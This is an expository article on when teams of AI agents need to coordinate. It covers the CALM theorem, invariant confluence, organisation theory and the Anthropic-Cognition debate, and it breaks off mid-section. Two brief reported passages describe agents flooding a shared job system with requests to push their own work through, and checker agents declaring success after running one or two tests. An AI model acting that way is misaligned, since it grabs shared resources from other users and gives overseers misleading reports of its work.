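# When AI Agents Need to Coordinate, and When Coordination Costs More Than It Gains

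## What coordination between agents is for

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, chooses an action such as a web search or a file edit, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task. Since about 2025, companies have increasingly put several agents on one task at the same time, and the separate pieces of work have to fit together at the end. Coordination means making agents wait for, check with or defer to one another so that the pieces fit. It takes time and money, and sometimes makes the result less accurate.

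People considering a team of agents often conflate two questions. The first is whether the task requires coordination to come out right. The second is whether a team would do the task better, faster or more cheaply than one agent. A team can be worth using on a task that needs a lot of coordination, and it may not be worth using even when the task needs none.

### Agents, contexts and teams

Providers measure and bill model use in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word. An agent's context is the text it can take into account at one time, and every model has a maximum. The programmer Simon Willison, in *16 posts tagged “parallel-agents”*, puts that maximum at around a million tokens for most models in 2026. He adds that benchmarks frequently find better results below 200,000, so results often get worse well before the context is full.

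A single agent does the whole task in one continuous record of its work, and what it reads along the way tends to stay in that record. A team, or multi-agent system, is two or more agents working on parts of one task. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* emphasizes in its definition that each agent has a separate context. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents, and assembles their results.

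Anthropic's guide illustrates the separation with a customer-support agent that needs information about an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. If the agent looks up the order itself, more than 2,000 tokens of order history enter its context and stay there. If a subagent does the lookup, the support agent gets back only the status and date, in 50 to 100 tokens. But it never sees the history the subagent left out, which might contain the cause of the fault.

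### Four arrangements

freeCodeCamp's *How to build optimal AI agents that actually work*, a handbook for programmers, explains the choices with interns: one intern with a long to-do list, five interns who work separately, interns under a boss, or a group of peers. Leaving out the lone intern and adding a mixture gives the four usual arrangements for a team.

Independent agents don't communicate with one another, and a person or program combines their outputs. They may all attempt the same problem, as copies of the model do in Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025). Or each may work on a different part. For example, Anthropic often assigns separate agents to separate files when it looks for security flaws in software.

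With an orchestrator and subagents, each subagent reports only to the orchestrator. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, uses this arrangement, with the main agent editing the files and sending subagents to search the code. Its weakness is that anything one subagent learns and another needs must pass through the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which the subagent checking security finds a flaw in the login system that changes what the subagent checking the architecture should conclude. The second subagent learns of the flaw only if the orchestrator notices the connection and passes the finding on.

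When agents discuss as peers, none of them is in charge. They read and write to a shared forum, document or database, so all of them can see a finding as soon as one posts it. Anthropic warns that they may duplicate work or, worse, get stuck in loops where two agents keep replying to each other's notes, using tokens without settling anything.

In the mixed arrangement, an orchestrator oversees the whole job, and some of the agents under it exchange findings directly, typically on the one part that needs close collaboration.

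How well agents work together as peers is an open question. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when each treats the other as a tool, with well-defined requests and results, but have trouble working as long-lived equals. In one of its experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Freedom to choose where to search may explain more of this gap than the forum does, because the researchers had told the independent agents to look only in each project's core code, and about half of the flaws the forum agents found were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

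### Two examples: regional reports and a shared budget

Suppose five agents each write a market report on one region: North America, Latin America, Europe, Africa and Asia. Anthropic uses nearly the same example, market trends in Asia and in Europe, to illustrate work that agents can do in parallel with no shared context. The job is finished once somebody puts the five reports in one folder. If the Asia report arrives a day late, the Europe report is just as good. The reports might use different currencies or repeat each other, but nothing in one report can make another one wrong.

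Now suppose five agents each request money for one division of a company, and the requests together may not exceed 50 million dollars. They ask for 14, 12, 11, 9 and 8 million. Each request is sensible and far below the limit, so no agent can find the problem by checking its own request. The first four total 46 million, which is within the limit, but the fifth raises the total to 54 million. The formal test for coordination is whether new information can invalidate an earlier valid result. It can in the budget task, which makes that task non-monotone. In a monotone task, such as the reports, new information can only add to earlier results.

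The five budget requests therefore have to be considered together before any of them becomes final. One person or agent could compare them all and settle the conflict. The agents could also take turns, each checking how much money remains before it asks. The last agent would then find 4 million left, and the order would determine which division that hurts.

A single agent would not have had this problem, because it would hold all five divisions in one context and could add up the numbers. The limit of 50 million applies no matter who does the task, but agents need to coordinate to stay within it only when they share the work.

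Anthropic's researchers encountered the problem of a shared limit when they asked agents to manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth and gave them no other means to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Decomposition, communication and coordination

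The examples help distinguish three things that the word "teamwork" covers. Decomposition is a particular way of dividing a task into parts, such as by region or by company division. Communication is any passing of information between agents. Coordination, as described above, requires an agent to wait, check or defer.

The regional reports need decomposition but hardly any communication, since each agent only hands in its text. The budget needs more than communication. Suppose all five agents post their requests on a shared board and see that the total, 54 million, is 4 million too high. If each agent cuts its own request by 4 million, the total falls to 34 million and 16 million goes unused. If each leaves the cutting to the others, the total stays at 54 million. In both cases the agents have all the information, but they have no rule for deciding which of them should cut.

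A case like the five identical cuts could happen in practice, because agents built on the same model, with similar instructions, tend to make the same choice. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a joint programming project, 18 of them gave their separate code branches the same name.

Dividing up the work can also replace coordination. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared body of code. An agent that wanted to change the code submitted a pull request, a proposed change that somebody must merge into the common version. Agents on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files and often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged because they hardly worked together. The typical agent kept to files that it had written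 almost entirely itself. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and got their changes merged. All the games were bad, even when the changes merged cleanly.

### Four reasons to use a team

People give four reasons for using a team, and the evidence for one of them does little to support the others.

A result is correct if it meets the conditions stated for it, whatever order the agents worked in. Correctness is a weak reason to create a team, because dividing the work is usually what puts correctness at risk, as in the budget. Checking is the exception. Anthropic recommends a subagent that only tests the main agent's work, since a tester needs the product and the criteria but very little of the history. In Anthropic's account, these checkers most often fail by running one or two tests, seeing them pass and declaring success.

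Quality is what makes one acceptable result better than another, such as a report that draws on more sources. Anthropic says the main benefit of running agents in parallel is thoroughness, not speed. Specialisation can also improve quality. An agent with more than about 20 tools often picks the wrong one, so several agents with a few tools each may do better. That advantage may be shrinking, since an agent can now search for the tool it needs instead of keeping every tool's description in its context.

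People expect speed to be the strongest reason to use multiple agents. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic as saying that parallel tool calls cut the time for complex research queries by up to 90 per cent, but Anthropic also warns in its guide that teams often take longer overall than a single agent. Both can be true because parallel work is much faster than the same work done in sequence, but a team usually does far more work than a single agent would have done.

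The last reason is capacity. The task may involve more material than one context can hold, or more than an agent can handle well. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, argues that the real value of a subagent in long-running work is how much it keeps out of the orchestrator's context. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, bases the argument on a single incident and calls it exploratory, but it closely fits the order-history example. It also explains why using a subagent can make sense even when nothing runs in parallel.

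### The dispute of June 2025, and where it stands

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the system behind Claude Research, in which a lead agent plans a search and launches several subagents to carry it out in parallel. On Anthropic's internal research test, the system beat a single agent running Claude Opus 4 by 90.2 per cent, using 3.75 times as many tokens. Willison (2025) wrote that the description had ended his scepticism about such systems. But Epoch AI attributes many of the gains of agent teams to the extra tokens they use, and Anthropic's comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work and how much from using more tokens.

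In "Don't Build Multi-Agents", an essay published by Cognition, the start-up behind the programming agent Devin, co-founder Walden Yan objected that subagents lack shared context. Yan later gave an example in a session summarised in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Two subagents build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. Neither sees the other's work, so the background comes out in the style of a different game, and the bird neither matches it nor moves properly. Each subagent made many small decisions that nobody wrote down, and those decisions clashed. According to the notes *Cognition / Devin*, Yan's remedy was to give agents the full record of earlier work instead of a short message about their own piece. An easy way to guarantee this is to use one agent.

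The two positions were closer than their titles suggested. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, argued within days that they did not conflict, partly because Cognition's own design included a separate model to compress long records, which Kellogg counted as a second agent. Anthropic had also conceded the central point, writing that teams were a poor fit for work in which agents must share the same context or depend heavily on one another, and gave most coding tasks as an example. Epoch AI attributed the difference to what the agents work on. Research subagents read the web and change nothing that the others rely on, much like the people writing the regional reports, while coding agents change shared files, so one agent's edit can break another's.

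Since then each company has moved some way towards the other. In April 2026, ten months after the essay, Cognition (2026) announced a sequel, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". On its blog, Cognition says that a "narrower class" of teams now works, in which several agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded". Many agents may read, review and advise, but only one at a time makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes how this works in practice, with a second agent reviewing the first one's code, or a small, fast model consulting a larger, more expensive one on hard points.

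Cognition's products have gone further than that formula suggests. Cognition says Devin can break up a large task and delegate it to a team of other Devins, each on its own isolated machine. In November 2026 it launched Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devin agents on projects that last days or weeks, according to *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026). Isolated machines stop two agents from editing the same copy of a file, but they don't prevent the clash between the bird and the background, which somebody still has to catch when the pieces come together.

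Anthropic now recommends subagents more sparingly. Its *Building agents* (October 2026) reported that in comparisons across several corporate customers, a single agent that loaded written instructions for special jobs as needed frequently beat a design with subagents on quality, and often cost less and ran faster. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one customer measured roughly double the speed, but notes that Anthropic names none of the customers. That makes the claim hard to check, although it goes against Anthropic's interest in selling tokens. In an experiment from Anthropic's earlier guide, subagents acting as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer also spent more tokens on coordinating than on the work itself. Anthropic still uses its multi-agent research system, and it still recommends subagents when a single agent's context has grown long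 enough to hurt its results, when several tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts, or when one agent struggles with its tools or with conflicting instructions.

The choice between one agent and several now arises in ordinary products. By the autumn of 2026, Shao reports, OpenAI's Dots could run teams of agents through OpenAI's coding product, Codex. Claude Code had several types of subagent built in by then, and according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, it often starts them without a request from the user. These subagents cannot talk to one another. For work that requires it, Anthropic offers a separate feature called agent teams, which it describes as heavier and more expensive. It advises using one agent when two would edit the same file, or when each step needs the full output of the one before.

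## A formal test for whether coordination is needed

The budget task fails because a fifth request can overturn a verdict that was right for the first four. The CALM theorem (Consistency As Logical Monotonicity), from distributed computing, builds on this observation to separate the tasks that several machines can do correctly without coordinating from those they can't. It concerns databases and ordinary programs, which behave far more predictably than language models, so some of its assumptions fail when agents replace the machines.

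### Finding loops and finding garbage

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) introduces the theorem with two problems that look almost identical. The first is detecting deadlock in a database. A transaction sometimes has to wait for another to release a lock, and if A waits for B while B waits for A, neither can finish until the database finds the loop and breaks it. When the database runs on many machines, each machine records only some of the waiting, and a loop may run across several of them. The machines send one another their records, and any machine whose records contain a loop can report it at once, because later messages can reveal more loops but can't make this one disappear.

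Programs also have to free memory by deleting garbage, which is any object they can no longer reach through a chain of references from their starting point. Again, each machine has only some of the references. If a machine deletes an object because it has no record of any reference to it, a message from another machine may then show that the object was in use. Before deleting anything, the machine must check with all the others to establish that it has received "everything there is to hear".

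Both problems are about chains in a network of links. One machine can detect a loop by finding a chain, but identifying garbage requires knowing that a chain doesn't exist anywhere. The same difference arises when a team of agents looks for security flaws in a large program. Each agent can report a flaw as soon as it finds one, but nobody can report that the program has no flaws until every agent has finished.

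### The theorem and its proof

A history is everything that has arrived so far, such as requests, messages or ballots. One history extends another if it contains everything in the other and possibly more, so the requests {14, 12} extend the request {14}. Similarly, one outcome extends another if it keeps all the information in the other and possibly adds more. A folder of three regional reports extends a folder with two of them. But the outcomes "the requests fit within 50 million" and "the requests do not fit" are incompatible, so neither extends the other.

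Write f(h) for the correct outcome after history h. A task is monotone if, for all histories h and h′,

h′ extends h ⇒ f(h′) extends f(h).

The regional reports pass the test because a new report only adds to the folder, but the budget fails because the fifth request changes the correct answer from "fits" to "does not fit".

According to the CALM theorem, a task can be implemented consistently without coordination if and only if it is monotone. "Consistently" means that the outcome depends only on what arrived, not on when or in what order. It doesn't require every machine to have the same data at every moment.

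"Coordination" is harder to define, because machines that hold scattered facts have to send them to one another. In *Relational transducers for declarative networking*, Ameloot, Neven and Van den Bussche (2010), who first proved the theorem, considered a ban on all communication too drastic. They call a program coordination-free if, for every input, the facts can be distributed so that the machines produce the full answer without reading any messages. Often it is enough to give every machine all the facts. If a program needs messages under every distribution, those messages must do something other than move facts around, and they count that as coordination.

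One direction of the proof is easy. Suppose the task is monotone, and each machine sends out its facts, forwards the facts it receives, and keeps computing answers from whatever facts it has. Because the task is monotone, no answer computed from partial facts is ever wrong. Eventually every machine has all the facts, and so all the answers.

For the other direction, suppose a program is coordination-free and always correct. Let I be a set of facts, J a larger set that includes I, and t any correct answer for I. Under some distribution of I, a machine outputs t before reading any message. Now suppose J is distributed instead, with that machine holding exactly the same share as before and a different machine holding all the extra facts. The first machine still hasn't read any message, so it outputs t again. It can't take the answer back, and the program is always correct, so t must be correct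 for J as well. Every correct answer for I is therefore also correct for J, so the task is monotone.

The argument depends only on what the first machine has not yet received, so faster or cleverer computation on the facts it already has wouldn't help.

### From a conjecture to Complete CALM

Hellerstein proposed CALM as a conjecture in 2010, in a keynote at the database theory conference PODS. In the original wording, a program can run consistently without coordination exactly when it can be written in monotonic Datalog, a query language based on logic. Ameloot and colleagues found that this is false if taken literally, because Datalog can express only queries that can be answered in polynomial time, and some monotone queries take longer. They instead proved the version that refers to monotonicity rather than Datalog, for database queries on networks of "relational transducers". These are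 idealised machines that store tables, receive facts one at a time, and always respond in the same way to the same tables and message.

*Win-Move is Coordination-Free (Sometimes)* (2013) extends the theorem to machines that have information about how the data are placed, which lets them answer some non-monotone queries without coordinating. For example, if one machine is assigned every order from customer 17 and has none, it can conclude by itself that none exists. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) extends the theorem beyond databases, proving a version for copies of the same data on several machines, where outcomes can be ordered by any partial order.

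Hellerstein's *Complete CALM* (2026) gives the broadest version so far. He remarks that people had long applied CALM well beyond what anyone had proved. His framework leaves out programming languages and machines. It defines a task as a table of the outcomes permitted for each history, together with an order on histories and an order on outcomes. For tasks with one permitted outcome per history, he proves that runs are consistent exactly when the task is monotone. Runs are consistent if, whatever they have already announced, they can still reach a common state after any further input that extends what each has received.

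### An election with three voters

Hellerstein works through a small election. Three voters each cast at most one ballot, for candidate a or candidate b, and can't change it. The outcome is whichever candidate has a majority of the three, or "no result yet" while neither does. These are some of the histories that begin with a vote for a:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
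| a | – | – | no result yet |
| a | b | – | no result yet |
| a | b | a | a wins |
| a | b | b | b wins |
| a | a | – | a wins |
| a | a | b | a wins |

If "no result yet" contains no information about the winner, then both "a wins" and "b wins" extend it, and the election is monotone. As the ballots a, b and a arrive, the outcomes are "no result yet", "no result yet" and "a wins", and each extends the one before. Once two ballots for a have arrived, the outcome is "a wins" whether or not the remaining ballot arrives. Several machines could therefore count these ballots in any order and announce what they find without contradicting one another.

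If we change only the order on outcomes, so that all three are incompatible, the election is no longer monotone. If a machine announces "no result" after one ballot for a and one for b, a third ballot for either candidate would contradict it. It can still announce "a wins" after two ballots for a, because every longer history gives the same outcome. Coordination is therefore needed only for announcing that there is no winner.

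The orders depend on what people will do with the announcement. If a broadcaster reports that nobody has a majority yet, the final count can't contradict the report. But if the rules give the seat to the incumbent as soon as an official declares that nobody won, a late ballot can't change the result. Hellerstein treats an outcome as irrevocable once a system has emitted it, because somebody may already have acted on it.

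The test is useful because the theorem gives a definite answer once someone has chosen the orders, but it is easy to abuse because the theorem doesn't determine which orders to use. An order in which every outcome counts as an extension of every other would make the election monotone under any counting rule, so the result would be worthless. The counting rule also matters. If the outcome were "the candidate who is ahead", candidate a would be ahead after one ballot and candidate b might be ahead after three, so the task would be non-monotone under any sensible order.

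### Commitments

Earlier versions of CALM show only that a non-monotone task needs coordination somewhere. Hellerstein identifies what that coordination must accomplish, which he calls a commitment. A commitment is an irrevocable decision that rules out a possible outcome that no remaining outcome includes. In the strict version of the election, announcing "no result" after ballots for a and b rules out both "a wins" and "b wins". The announcement is safe only if an official closes the polls, so that the third ballot can't count. Closing the polls is the commitment. Locks, votes and similar mechanisms enforce commitments.

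He finds three recurring kinds of outcome that need commitments. Some put simultaneous events in order, as when two agents edit the same line of a file and one edit has to come first. Some choose one of several competing values, such as who leads a group or which division gets the last 4 million. Others exclude input that has not yet arrived, such as closing the polls or publishing a final total.

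A system can also make unnecessary commitments. In the lenient version of the election, the official could announce "no result yet" and leave the polls open. If the official closes them instead, the voters lose a ballot unnecessarily. Similarly, a team of agents makes an unnecessary commitment when it votes on a decision that later work would have settled anyway.

Not every commitment requires messages. Each voter's choice between *a* and *b* is a commitment, since voting for *a* rules out every future in which that voter chose *b*. But no one else can make a conflicting choice, because only that voter can cast the vote. Coordination becomes necessary when two parties could each make the same decision differently, so methods that avoid conflict often give each decision one owner.

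### Tasks with several right answers

Most work that people give to agents has more than one acceptable result. For such tasks, Hellerstein replaces monotonicity with a stronger condition, lifted monotonicity. For any finite set of outcomes that a task permits after a history, that history and every longer one must each permit some outcome that extends all of them. He proves that runs are consistent exactly when this condition holds. Checking pairs of outcomes is enough, including pairs after different histories, because if every two can be combined, so can any larger number.

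One of his examples is a tool that traces the routes by which computers reach a service. Any set of genuine routes is a permitted answer, as long as it includes the beginnings of the longer ones. Two runs may find different routes, but both answers are permitted, and so is the combined set, so this task needs no coordination. His contrasting example is the order of two transactions, A and B. Either order is permitted, but A can't come both before and after B, so the machines have to agree on one order.

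The dispute between Cognition and Anthropic was partly about a case of this kind. In Yan's Flappy Bird example, any single art style would be acceptable for the whole game, but if the two subagents choose different styles, no finished game can match both. The problem is that the acceptable answers exclude each other, not that there are many of them. A list of sources for a report has far more acceptable versions than a game has art styles, yet that alone causes no trouble.

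### Two agents and a budget of 100

Suppose two agents share a budget of 100, and each decides to spend 60. Each sees a balance of 100, so each purchase is valid on its own, but together they total 120. Messages don't prevent the overspending if neither agent waits for them, since each may have spent its 60 before the other's message arrives.

Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) developed a test for this situation in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*. The test uses an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as "total spending is at most 100". Operations are invariant confluent if any two copies of the data that start from the same valid state and change separately, each remaining valid, can always be merged into a valid state. They prove that a system can keep the invariant without coordination, while always responding and eventually bringing the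 copies into agreement, if and only if its operations are invariant confluent. Here they are not, because one copy holds A's 60, the other holds B's 60, and the merged total of 120 breaks the limit.

Whether coordination is needed depends on both the operation and the invariant. If a bank balance must stay above zero, simultaneous withdrawals can break the rule, but simultaneous deposits can't. Deleting employees can't break a rule that every employee number is unique, but it can break a rule that at least one employee must remain, for example if only two are left and two clerks each delete a different one. Small changes in the task can also matter. If two machines must each assign the number 5, one to Stan and the other to Mary, the merged records will contain a duplicate. If each machine can instead assign any unused number from its own separate range, no duplicate can arise.

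Bailis and colleagues applied the test to TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier's orders. Ten of its twelve conditions need no coordination. The other two require consecutive order numbers. Because their prototype coordinated only to assign those numbers, it processed 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers, about 25 times the previous best result.

Hellerstein shows that invariant confluence is lifted monotonicity applied to databases. In the shared budget example, once both agents have requested their purchases, the permitted outcomes are that nobody has spent anything, that A has spent 60, or that B has spent 60. "A has spent 60" and "B has spent 60" have no common extension, because no permitted outcome contains both purchases. If neither agent could ever spend more than 50, a common extension would always exist.

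Coordination would prevent the overspending but would not determine which agent gets the money. If the agents take turns, A may go first in one run and B in the next. Hellerstein and Alvaro write that coordination controls this kind of variation but does not remove it. They also describe repairing the damage afterwards instead of coordinating. For example, an online shop that sells its last item twice may send one customer an apology and a coupon. This works for purchases the agents can cancel, but less well for money that has already left the account.

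*When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) tested language-model agents on four tasks with shared limits, involving a budget, a headcount, a production schedule and a list of programming jobs. Three models did each task ten times. When agents saw only their own part and a program joined the results without review, no result was valid for any model. When an orchestrator reconciled conflicts, validity largely recovered. These are small simulations of tasks that Ju selected to illustrate the theory, and the models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) are well behind the best ones of late 2026. A stronger model still couldn't add up requests it hasn't seen, although it might guess that other agents need money too and ask for less.

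### Waiting for everyone is coordination

An orchestrator that collects five reports before writing a summary is coordinating, in the theorem's sense, if the summary depends on there being no sixth report. Engineers would usually call this gathering results rather than coordination.

The simplest example, from Ameloot and colleagues, is checking whether a set spread over several machines is empty. A machine that holds no members can't answer yes on its own, because another machine may hold one. So each machine with no members sends its name to the others, and a machine answers yes only after it has received the names of all the others. Even if one machine held all the data, it would have to check that the others had none.

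To know that it has heard from everyone, a machine needs a list of everyone taking part. Ameloot and colleagues prove that machines without such a list can compute only monotone queries. An orchestrator that started five subagents has the list, so it can tell when the last one has reported. On a forum where agents come and go, no one can be sure they have seen every objection.

A non-monotone job may need only one barrier, a fixed point at which the job waits for every agent. In the company budget, the five agents can work out their requests independently. One agent can then wait for all five requests, add them up and decide what to cut, without any discussion. This coordination takes as long as the wait for the slowest request plus one step of deciding. If the agents argued about the cuts throughout their work, they would be coordinating far more than the task requires.

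Systems often have more barriers than they need. Hellerstein's example is MapReduce, a design for processing large amounts of data in batches. It put a barrier into every exchange of data between machines, so even monotone steps, such as matching records from two tables, had to wait for all their input. Database engines usually wait only at steps that need all the input, such as computing a total. An orchestrator that waits for a whole round of subagents to finish before starting new ones resembles MapReduce in this respect.

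Giving up on a slow worker is also a commitment. The orchestrator may be right to publish the total after ten minutes without the fifth request, but then either that request no longer counts or the total may turn out to be wrong.

The position of the barrier also matters. Hellerstein analyses a common database design in which the machines first agree on a single log of commands, then apply it in order to every copy of the data. Only agreeing on the log requires coordination, so extra locks while applying it would be pure overhead. He proves more generally that an earlier stage can make all the commitments the later stages need. If an orchestrator has fixed each division's share of the budget, for instance, the agents that plan the spending within each share don't have to check with one another again.

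### Where language-model agents depart from the theorem

The machines in the original proof are deterministic and pass facts between them intact. Ju's version for the work of organisations likewise assumes deterministic evaluation and reliable delivery of messages. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) argues that language-model agents break such assumptions. Each output is a random sample, messages are natural-language text with no guaranteed format, and their meaning can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step.

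Randomness does little to weaken the negative half of the theorem, the claim that non-monotone tasks need coordination. Suppose an agent sees four budget requests and, on some runs, announces that everything fits. If a fifth request would exceed the budget but hasn't reached the agent, the agent will still make the announcement on some runs, and it will be wrong. The agent can rule out this error only by never making the announcement. However, people may accept a team that fails occasionally, and the theorem doesn't cover partial success.

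The positive half, that monotone tasks need no coordination, is a weaker assurance for agents than for ordinary programs. Hellerstein's framework allows different outcomes to count as equivalent, such as two paraphrases of one answer. Lifted monotonicity covers acceptable answers that exclude each other, such as art styles. But a miscalculated market share in the Asia report isn't a permitted outcome, so the result is wrong even though the task is monotone. One of Ju's tasks, passing support tickets from one level to the next, only required its steps to happen in order. Without an orchestrator, it was valid in every run with GPT-4.1 mini, but in only 60 per cent with Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. Ju attributes the difference to the models' capability, which is odd, since GPT-4.1 mini is generally the weaker model. A checker may still be worth having on a monotone task, to catch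 errors rather than to settle conflicts.

Hellerstein and Alvaro raised the possibility of a "stochastic CALM", a theorem about outcomes that are close enough or right on average. They were thinking of Hogwild!, a method of training machine-learning models on several processors that overwrite one another's work without locks and still reach a good solution. The 2026 framework lists which outcomes a task permits but not their probabilities, so it doesn't provide such a theorem.

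The theorem also relies on histories that only grow, and loose messages can break this assumption. Facts disappear when a subagent condenses 2,000 tokens of order history into a line, or when an agent compresses its own record to save space. A later conclusion may then fail to extend an earlier one, even though the task itself is monotone.

Merging text has similar problems. Li and Lee prove that copies which have received the same inputs are certain to reach the same state only if the order and grouping of merges don't matter and merging the same thing twice has no further effect. Putting reports in a folder meets these requirements, provided that a duplicate replaces the original. Asking a language model to combine two summaries may not meet any of them. If the combined summary gives more weight to whatever the model read last, the result depends on the order of arrival, which consistency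 is supposed to rule out. A team can often avoid this by keeping the original reports and summarising once at the end.

The structure of the task still seems to predict some failures of language-model teams. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports how often, in 600 sessions across six scenarios, one agent read a value that another then changed, so that the first may have been relying on an old value. This happened in 90 of 100 sessions in the one scenario where agents shared data they could change, and never in the other five. All the sessions used one model, GPT-4o, in one framework, with agents taking turns in a fixed order, so the 90 per cent rate may not apply to other teams. The result for the other five scenarios is easier to generalise, because in those scenarios no value could change after an agent had read it.

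The greatest difficulty is that people often don't write down what would make a result correct. Bailis and colleagues warn that their test protects only the conditions somebody has stated, and that a missing condition can lead a system to skip coordination it needs. Databases usually have at least some of their conditions written down, while agents typically get a few paragraphs of instructions. No one told the two Flappy Bird subagents that the styles had to match, and without that condition their task would have counted as monotone.

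The regional reports look safe partly because they have so few requirements. If all five must use the same currency, several currencies would be acceptable, but someone has to choose one for all the agents. If the Europe report must also state whether Europe is the fastest-growing region, that claim may turn out to be false when the Asia report arrives. This requirement makes the task non-monotone, even though people wouldn't normally call it coordination. The result of the test can also depend on how people divide a task and what they assume about it. When Ju reclassified ten business tasks under other reasonable assumptions about timing, shared resources and review, three of them switched between monotone and non-monotone.

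When a database's owners can't state their conditions completely, Bailis and colleagues recommend falling back on serializable transactions, which guarantee the same result as running the operations one after another. The nearest equivalent for agents is to have one agent do the work, or to have several agents take strict turns, each with the full results of those before it.

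## What organisation theory says about dividing work

The CALM theorem can establish that a task needs coordination, but not which form would take the least effort, or how to divide the task so that it needs less coordination. Managers had both problems long before distributed databases existed, and organisation theorists have worked on them since the 1960s. The theorists were thinking of offices and factories, so some of their conclusions are about the work itself and others are about the people doing it.

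### Thompson's three patterns

In his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*, the sociologist James D. Thompson classified the units of an organisation by how work flows between them. In pooled interdependence, no work flows between the units, and each contributes separately to the whole, like the five agents that write regional reports. In sequential interdependence, work flows one way, as when one factory makes components and another assembles them. In reciprocal interdependence, work flows both ways, as when an airline's maintenance crews supply working planes to its flight crews, who return them in need of maintenance.

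Each pattern needs more coordination than the one before. *Interdependence* (Victor and Blackburn, 1987) quotes Thompson's view that in pooled work "action can proceed without regard to action in other positions". In sequential work, everyone has to readjust if one unit makes a mistake. In reciprocal work, each unit has to keep adjusting to what the others do, even when nobody makes a mistake.

Thompson matched each pattern to a mechanism just strong enough for it. Standard rules are enough for pooled work. For example, instructions written once can tell all five report writers to use dollars and the same headings, and the agents never have to talk. Sequential work needs a plan or schedule that must be revised whenever a stage runs late. Reciprocal work needs mutual adjustment, in which the units exchange information as they work and change what they do in response. This takes the most effort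 because the communication lasts as long as the work does. Mutual adjustment would also work for the regional reports, but the agents would spend effort on discussions that hardly affect the result.

The mechanism also affects how easily anyone can judge the work. According to one of the book's propositions, as listed in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), organisations judge rule-governed units on whether they follow the rules, scheduled units on whether they fill their quotas, and mutually adjusting units on how much confidence the other units have in them. A short program can check that an agent's report is in dollars and arrived on time, but somebody has to read both agents' work to check whether one took proper account of the other's findings.

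Victor and Blackburn say that field studies generally support Thompson's matching, though the results they list are mixed. Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig found in 1976 that more interdependent units relied more on unscheduled meetings and direct contact, and less on rules and plans. But Lynch found in 1974 that more interdependent units had more rules, the opposite of what Thompson's matching predicts. These are correlations, so they don't show that a unit would have needed more effort to coordinate if it had used a different mechanism.

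### Grouping the closest dependencies first

Thompson's propositions describe what rational organisations try to do, though people often read them as advice. Such organisations group positions to keep coordination costs low. They put reciprocally dependent positions into one small, local group with some autonomy. If there are no reciprocal dependencies, they group positions that form a sequence, and if there are no sequences either, they group people who do similar work. If reciprocal dependencies still cross the boundaries between groups, they link those groups into a larger one or set up a task force.

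Many agent teams reverse this order. They divide agents by type of work, with separate agents for planning, implementing, testing and reviewing, although each depends on what the others do to the same code. Thompson would have predicted the high coordination overhead in Anthropic's experiment with those four roles. Following his order, one agent would plan and write a whole feature, and a second agent would take a different one.

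Dividing work into groups only helps if the dependencies come in clusters. The economist Herbert Simon, in a 1962 essay on complex systems, called a system nearly decomposable if its components interact strongly within groups and weakly, though not negligibly, between them. His example was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, but differences between rooms last much longer. For a short time, one can study each room as though the others didn't exist.

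Suppose a job has six subtasks, A to F. A, B and C all depend on one another, and so do D, E and F. The only other dependency is between C and D. If one agent takes A, B and C and another takes D, E and F, they have one dependency to coordinate. If one takes A, B and D and the other takes C, E and F, they have five. Both divisions give each agent three subtasks, so dividing the work evenly is not enough to choose between them.

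Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020), in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, describe classic organisation design in much the same way. Managers combined closely linked subtasks into one job so that whoever held it could resolve most of the dependencies alone. But this assumes that managers understand the dependencies before the work starts. Raveendran and colleagues argue that in most organisations today some dependencies emerge only during the work, so workers end up redesigning their own jobs. An orchestrator that divides a programming job before any agent has read the code may likewise assign C and D to different agents, because the link between them hasn't been discovered yet.

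### Galbraith on uncertainty and information

Jay Galbraith's *Organization Design* (1974) traces the need for coordination to uncertainty, and uses this to explain why organisations with uncertain tasks take different forms from those with predictable ones. Its main influence was Simon's theory of the limits of human cognition. If people can foresee everything, they can write rules and plans in advance. The less they can foresee, the more information they have to process during the work. They refer exceptions to a manager, and when there are more than the manager can handle, decisions are delayed.

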